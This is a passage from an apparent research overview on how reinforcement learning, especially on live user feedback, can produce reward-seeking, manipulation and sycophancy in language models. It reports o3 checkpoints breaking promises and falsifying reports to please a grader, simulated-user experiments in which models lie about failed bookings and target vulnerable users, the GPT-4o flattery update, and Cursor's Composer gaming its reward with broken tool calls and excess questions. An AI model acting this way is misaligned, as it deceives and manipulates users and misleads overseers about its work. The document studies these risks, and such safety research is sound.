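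These figures assume the most favorable kind of transfer. The toy model's simulations used up to 10,000 environments with different starting conditions, and transfer weakened as environments became less alike. Reward-seeking still became more common as the variety of environments increased, provided it helped on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skills. The simulations had to rescale the distances between environments to make different cases comparable, so only the trends are meaningful, not the number of environments at which reward-seeking prevailed.

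The model also simplifies a great deal by sorting every attempt into one of two classes, treating reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adding up the transfer from different environments. Its least realistic assumption may be that ordinary skills don't help reward-seeking attempts, since even an AI system that can predict exactly what a grader will reward still has to be able to write the program.

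Dropping this assumption could make reward-seeking more or less likely to spread. If ordinary skill raises S as well as L, the gap may last longer and reward-seeking may spread more easily. But one commenter suggested that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill and add nothing of its own. The gap would then be zero, so no amount of variety would create pressure toward reward-seeking. Reasoning about a grader also takes up words, so a length penalty could make the gap negative.

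The toy model is still untested on real training runs. The most useful test would be to measure the skill gap, learnability and transfer in small language models and check whether the toy model's equations predict what happens. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition is one way to measure some of the pressures involved.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) provides evidence that real models have become more reward-seeking. The team changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behavior changed accordingly.

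To change a model's beliefs, the team trained it on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated a false claim as true. Some claimed that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model could not copy the behavior from them.

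Teaching a model only about the grader was not enough. A model might conclude that users probably like comprehensions too, and write them to please users. Each model therefore also read documents claiming that another party, such as users, wanted the opposite. The team trained two copies with the preferences reversed and calculated

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants comprehensions) − logit(rate when the grader wants loops)

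where each rate is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered quotation marks and ways of handling errors, choices that usually have little effect on whether a program works. To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measurements usually identified the party a version was trained to please, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's leaning toward the grader and to weak training of that version.

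They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities, with no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies to cover every combination of parties and preferences, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the models were not just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

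A further experiment gave the models a reason not to please the grader. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. In the test, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then had to either break the promise or leave its programming task unfinished. The rates of broken promises were as follows:

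| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Most of the large difference in the promise test comes from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which cut the late checkpoint's rate of broken promises to 9%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. An effect common to both sets can't explain why the two late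 copies behaved so differently.

Using a forbidden editing tool is an ordinary shortcut, not an extreme solution, but the result still helps show where the search for exploits takes place. The synthetic documents gave the model new beliefs but no rewards, and its behavior moved toward what it believed the grader wanted. A model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have changed its behavior this way.

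The team also tested gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 before and after Redwood Research trained them to exploit unit tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in comprehension use in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits from training, so the models appear to have learned something more general than those exploits.

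Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models to cheat and found only a slight general tendency to look for exploits. The two findings are compatible, because choosing a comprehension over a loop takes a model almost no effort, while searching through files for a reward function takes more. Sensitivity to a grader's style preferences is therefore weak evidence of a strong drive for reward. The promise test is stronger evidence, because the model had to lie to side with the grader.

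### A failed replication on Olmo 3

The o3 trend comes from one training run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the trend did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR (reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check).

The method might have missed reward-seeking that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor setup. Their models could also answer direct questions about the implanted claims but fail to recall them during a task, and even a model that wants reward can't act on the grader's preference if it doesn't think of it.

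The documents might also describe the grader or the other parties in terms that don't match the model's own ideas of them. Højmark and colleagues don't know how close the match has to be. They similarly worried that Kimi K2.5 has no obvious reason to care what OpenAI's leadership wants, because another company made it. Testing the method on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help. If the method missed that preference too, the null result for ordinary Olmo would be weak evidence that it has no such preference.

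Alternatively, Olmo's training may really not have made it more reward-seeking. A commercial run like o3's probably involved much more reinforcement learning and a greater variety of tasks. The toy model predicts little reward-seeking below some level of task variety and a lot above it, so it could fit both results. But until somebody measures that level, the toy model could fit almost any pair of results.

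RLVR does seem to affect Olmo's reasoning about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of RLVR. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that someone might be evaluating it. Earlier in training, supervised fine-tuning had raised this rate, and training on preference comparisons had then sharply lowered it. This finding doesn't contradict vigji's, because a model can notice an evaluation without doing what the evaluator wants.

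### Valuing reward or using it as a cue

A model that reliably follows its grader may do so because it wants to do what people intend and treats the grader as evidence of what that is, not because it values reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-meaning model that loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make the model want to hard-code answers, or it might give the model the false belief that developers want hard-coded answers. A developer could correct the false belief by explaining what people want, but this would not change a model that wants the reward.

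Other models may seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their goals. Each kind should respond differently to new information:

| What the model learns | Values the grader's approval | Uses approval to reach another goal | Treats the grader as a guide to what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers want the opposite of what the grader rewards | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Follows the developers |
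| Graders have no power over its future | Still follows the grader | Loses its reason to follow the grader | Still follows the grader if it seems a good guide |
| It may set its own reward, and developers will see | Sets it to the maximum | Declines if this would endanger its goal | Has no reason to accept |

Højmark and colleagues' experiments test the first of these situations. In the promise test, the late checkpoint sometimes wrote that leadership wanted honesty before choosing the answer it expected to pass the grader, which counts against the idea that it was only using the grader as a guide. The evidence from programming style is less clear because, in one transcript, the model recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that leadership wanted double ones, so it was not knowingly choosing between them.

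The experiments did not test the other two situations. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same team, notes that all their results fit both a model that values approval for itself and one that uses it to reach another goal. The paper proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals. If the model follows graders only when it believes they can, it probably uses approval to reach another goal.

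The distinction affects how worrying the o3 results are. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common first reaction to o3's late reasoning was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less concerning. A model with a hidden long-term goal would be more dangerous, because it might stop cooperating once graders could no longer affect that goal. A commenter on Turner's later essay on reward hacking doubted that o3 would take over its own reward signal if it could, but thought reinforcement learning might turn capable enough models into partial fitness-seekers.

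A model's written reasoning rarely shows whether it pursues reward itself. In an example from OpenAI, a model decided what to tell a company's board by asking what would "maximize final reward", but it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably and gave no reason for wanting any of them. Evidence from inside a network may help. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model used information about the grader, but a model that treated the grader as a guide, rather than pursuing reward itself, would use it too.

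Capable models can also recognize these tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in a prompt, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another, GPT-5.5, identified the conflict as a test and wrote its program in the users' style. Both would appear to care more about users than about the grader. The team implanted beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure whether the method will work on models that can tell when someone has altered their beliefs.

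## What changes when a model keeps training on feedback from real users?

Developers usually run reinforcement learning in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where the model will work. A model that rigs a test there harms nobody, and the developer can fix the task before release. Some companies now also train on deployment feedback, signals from real use such as ratings, accepted edits or return visits. Each rollout is then something the model did for a real person, and the score comes from someone the output may have affected. Training can therefore make an exploit common only after it has worked on real people.

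Unlike a fixed reward model, users can change in response to what a model does. Training on their feedback can therefore also favor outputs that raise the score by making users more generous raters.

### An assistant that changes its users

Suppose an assistant helps people with everyday decisions, and they rate each session from 0 to 1. Users always rate candid advice 0.7. Steering advice encourages users to leave more decisions to the assistant. New users find it pushy and rate it 0.6, but one session of it makes them reliant on the assistant, and reliant users rate it 0.9. Real people would presumably change more slowly, and some not at all.

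Which advice scores better depends on how many sessions count toward the score:

| Sessions counted | Total for candid advice | Total for steering advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 35.0 | 44.7 |

If training credits an answer only with the rating of its own session, steering a new user has a disadvantage of 0.1, and training suppresses it. If the next session's rating counts too, steering has the advantage, so the lead D in the growth equations changes sign even though the users and their ratings are the same. If the next session's rating is weighted by a discount factor γ, steering has the advantage when γ exceeds one-third.

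Crediting only the current session is not completely safe either, because earlier sessions may already have changed some users. If a share m of users is reliant and the model treats everyone alike, steering earns an average of

0.6(1 − m) + 0.9m

This exceeds 0.7 once more than a third of users are reliant. Suppose the model steers in a random 1% of sessions. At that rate, more than a third of regular users would be reliant after 41 sessions. Training would normally lower the rate before then. But if training is slow, the ratings begin to favor steering, and training then spreads steering to everyone else, even though no update counted a later rating.

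Steering earns 0.2 more than candor with each reliant user. A model that can recognize these users can therefore earn more by steering them, even if they make up far less than a third of all users.

### Retraining and optimizing end in different places

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of models that change the data they learn from. In one example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

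Let D(θ) be the data that the world produces after somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. The theory distinguishes two kinds of solution:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that the model itself has produced. Retraining on that data would leave the model unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its loss on its own data is lower than any other model's loss on the data that the other model would produce.

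Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose, for example, that a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ. If the model starts by predicting 50%, the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After retraining, the model predicts 60% and the coin lands heads 63% of the time. After another round, the prediction is 63% and the rate is 63.9%. With further retraining, both settle at about 64.3%.

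The optimal model predicts 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The model's average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the forecast's influence on the coin rises from 0.3 to 0.39, retraining settles at about 66%, while the optimal model predicts about 95%.

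Here the more extreme model is optimal, but repeated retraining doesn't reach it. Each round fits the latest data as given, so it doesn't reward the model for changing the data. An ideal maximizer that accounted for its effect on the data would choose the exaggerated forecast.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / c < 1

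where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β measures how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/c. If the condition fails, retraining can swing back and forth forever. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one-half and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 sees 0, retrains to predict 0, sees 1, and so on.

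Under similar conditions, the distance between the stable and optimal models is small and proportional to ε. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes the stable model as a good approximation of the optimal one under certain assumptions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and it gives methods for optimizing a model's effects directly. These methods help a developer who wants the lowest loss, but if the loss leaves out what happens to the users, they also bring training closer to the classical maximizer.

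The original convergence proof requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which it generally isn't for deep networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines the framework in terms of the network's predictions instead, and also finds a stable model by repeated retraining.

Training on ratings combines elements of both solutions. A policy gradient update credits an answer with its effect on every rating inside the counted time span, so within that span training favors answers that change the user in ways that raise ratings. It treats everything later as fixed, as repeated retraining does. In the assistant example, counting two sessions instead of one brings the user's new reliance into the objective.

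### When selection extends the time span

Other parts of the training setup may reward effects that last longer than the nominal time span. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that could improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and tests which training setups reveal it.

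One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points in the current round and raises it by 1 point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that gets credit only for the current round should still defect, and agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always did.

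Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward stayed the same and each learner still got credit only for the current round, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores at comparison time, so they were copied. More frequent comparisons and larger populations strengthened the effect.

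Some cooperation appeared even when the comparison came after every round, so a longer time span can't be the only explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation and a high current reward tend to occur together. The same correlation distorted Q-learning's estimates of the value of each action. In three of five runs, the Q-learning system kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though its discount factor was zero, which gives future rewards no weight.

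They also built a toy news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users whose interests the recommender matched came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. Because the environment's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change users, the experiment shows how selection can increase such changes, not how large they are on real platforms.

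A company adds a similar outer stage of selection when it compares several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best ratings after a month. In the assistant example, even if every update counts only the current session, a version that happened to steer users more would have reliant users after a month. They would rate it 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the company would keep that version.

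Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's influence go to the next. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to near the normal level, although small populations with a comparison after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news recommender, which is a more realistic setting. A company could try something similar by moving users between versions of its assistant, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on it.

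### The low-stakes argument

Constant retraining may also be a safeguard, since it can correct a mistake soon after it appears. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) argues this for situations where a small number of decisions can't matter much. When conditions change, the model may behave badly until training on the new data corrects it. If individual mistakes do little harm, the total harm during this adaptation is small, and the developer doesn't have to anticipate every situation.

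The formal version gives each possible output y at step t a utility U_t(y), which is the expected outcome if the system produces y and then behaves as intended ever after. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make, k the number of steps before the developer can train on the latest data, and T the total number of steps. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always behaves as intended, to be at most on the order of

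ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of ρk/√T. Ignoring constants, if ρ = 1 and k = 10, the average is 0.01 after a million decisions and 0.001 after 100 million.

The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, because U_t already includes everything that follows from an output. For convex losses, gradient descent on a steady stream of data keeps this sum within a constant multiple of √T. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect a similar result for them.

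The largest gap is in the objective. In the assistant example, U_t would include the harm that steering does to the user's independence, but the rating doesn't. Retraining every hour would only fit the model to the ratings sooner. Christiano doesn't claim that it would fix the objective, and presents the low-stakes setting as a way to isolate the problem of finding a good one. Nobody can calculate the true utilities, because some effects of a decision take years to appear.

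The argument also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources. Christiano warns that even if every decision is minor, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. A gradual increase in users' reliance fits that description. One commenter later concluded that current techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but several companies' experience with user feedback suggests that finding a good objective is still difficult.

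### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when some users reward harmful answers. They simulated the users with other language models and mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with these users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

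In one of the four kinds of conversation tested, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, users asked political questions and rewarded agreement. In a third, the model's booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, act as if nothing had gone wrong, or talk the user out of the trip.

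The remaining task comes closest to the assistant example. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's advice affected whether they did. Those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who tried the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, since it assumes the harmful choice pleases everyone in the short term.

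Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Before this training, the model almost never behaved this way, except sometimes in the advice task. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method was good at picking up which slight differences between answers raised the rating, which would let training reach extreme answers in small steps.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The descriptions originally implied that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the result also held without such obvious clues. Such a small group mattered because the model could tailor its answers. If it had given everyone the same answer, it would have had little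 to gain from harming 2% of users.

Averages can therefore hide the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the scores on these tests.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying and instead discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that passed.

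The same problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose which of them would reward manipulation, so the experiments don't show how many real people would reward it. They also don't show what happens over a long relationship, because conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

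### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

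A small shift in the weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 0.2 less than a candid one, and user ratings give it 0.3 more. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, flattery gains an advantage of

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w)

which is negative below w = 0.4 and positive above it. Going from 35% to 45% would turn a pressure against flattery into one in favor of it.

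Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update anyway. It had therefore selected the model a second time using the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

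OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By April 27 it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On April 28 it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the new behavior reached many people within a few days.

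The OpenAI case is good evidence that user ratings can make a model more agreeable than people want, since people like agreeableness in moderation. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account gives no figures for how often the model flattered users or how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI had also updated the model periodically, with five major updates of this kind in about a year, rather than training it continuously.

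In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Measuring those changes could reveal a harmful effect that a single rating misses. Rewarding a model for later ratings or return visits is riskier, because it also rewards the model for making users dependent. A developer can avoid this by using long-term measurements only to decide whether to release a model, not to reward it, although repeatedly selecting among many versions would bring back some of the pressure to make users dependent.

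### Training on accepted edits

Cursor often trains the models in its programming editor on feedback from users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes training this model with a policy gradient on more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

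In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the best policy makes a suggestion whenever p is above 25%. A reward based on the acceptance rate alone would have had a more extreme solution, which is to stay silent except when acceptance is practically certain.

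The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit came from interrupting programmers less often. Constant retraining suits this setting because the stakes are low, since a bad suggestion distracts the programmer only briefly, and because the reward depends only on the user's response to that suggestion.

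In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

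Training on real use also avoids a weakness of simulated environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production. Good behavior in simulation may therefore not carry over to real users.

But Composer learned two exploits during live training. Cursor originally discarded any interaction in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading files. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. A discarded attempt produces no update, so training probably did not strengthen the broken calls directly. More likely, training kept penalizing genuine attempts at hard tasks, and some of the probability they lost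 shifted to broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because Composer got no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never began to favor editing again, however many questions the model asked. Training on real use was therefore moving the model toward a clear case of an extreme solution, an agent that only asks questions and never edits. Its editing rate would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

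Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but easier to catch, because real users object when they don't get what they need. The two exploits suggest this protection is limited, since both relied on weaknesses in how Cursor converted users' behavior into a score, and a user's annoyance did not necessarily lower the reward. Cursor found the falling editing rate through its own monitoring.

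Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with hours between a user's responses. Users would then give feedback less often but on a complete result, which could expose shortcuts that look fine in a single edit. A longer task also gives the model more opportunities to influence the person who judges it. Cursor is exploring versions of its model for particular organizations as well. These could fit an organization's habits better, but they would also learn any behavior its staff reward by mistake.

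### Personal agents

Agents that manage a person's email, shopping and appointments have much more scope to change the user. Meta released one called Muse in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's AI models, which implies that Meta may otherwise train on them. That could be ordinary training on text, and the opt-out doesn't establish that Meta rewards Muse for user satisfaction or for changes in users' behavior.

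Muse also adapts without its parameters changing. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions are to infer users' goals, analyze each day's conversations overnight and note which prompts work on each person. One example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Meta did not dispute these findings and described Muse's memory as a way to make it more helpful.

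The instructions also direct agents to share what they learn, with identifying details removed, including lessons about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta told TIME that it uses this information to improve the overall product and does not pass it directly between users' agents. If Meta keeps the lessons that get the most response, they could spread persuasive habits much as training does. How Meta chooses among the lessons is not publicly known.

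OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, handle ongoing tasks across the apps a user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on individuals' content from ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex unless they opt out. Its reinforcement learning from human feedback also includes feedback from users whose settings allow it, according to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*. It is unclear whether ratings of Dots or their actions become a training reward.

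If either company does train its agents this way, the low-stakes argument will apply less well to them than to code suggestions. A personal agent can send a message or cancel a subscription, which may be hard to undo before the next update. It also deals with the same person for months and remembers what worked, so it has the time and information to benefit from changing that person.

### What slows this training and what strengthens it

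Real feedback is noisy. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes RLinf's open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If the programmer looks away from the screen, a good suggestion can be recorded as rejected. Jackson and colleagues found that live training of Composer needed large batches to make visible progress.

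Noise in user feedback protects better against mild exploits than against extreme ones. Suppose 70% of ordinary answers get a thumbs-up and an exploit raises this to 71%. Distinguishing the two rates by two standard errors takes about 8,200 rated uses of the exploit. If the exploit raises the rate to 80%, 64 uses are enough. Gradient training doesn't require statistical significance, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how soon a consistent push outweighs random ones.

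A popular product can supply these examples quickly. At 400 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million behavior occurs about 400 times. If developers train on enough of this data, it can therefore include many exploits that a sandbox run would probably never sample. Personalization adds to the pressure by letting a model use an exploit only on the people who reward it.

Updating in batches gives developers time to intervene, but the model keeps acting in the meantime. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests during one update cycle. Longer gaps between updates are not necessarily safer, because the data then come from an outdated version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

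Cursor also runs each new version of Composer through a set of evaluations and releases it only if there are no significant regressions. Such a check can stop an exploit only if it measures the behavior involved. OpenAI's evaluations looked good before the flattering update, and standard tests did not detect the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions.

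The developer can roll back a harmful version that gets through, but this doesn't undo its effects on users. Suppose half of the users in the assistant example are already reliant when the developer restores the original model. Steering now scores 0.75 on average, while candid advice still scores 0.7. Training on current ratings would therefore bring steering back, even though the same method suppressed it when all users were new.
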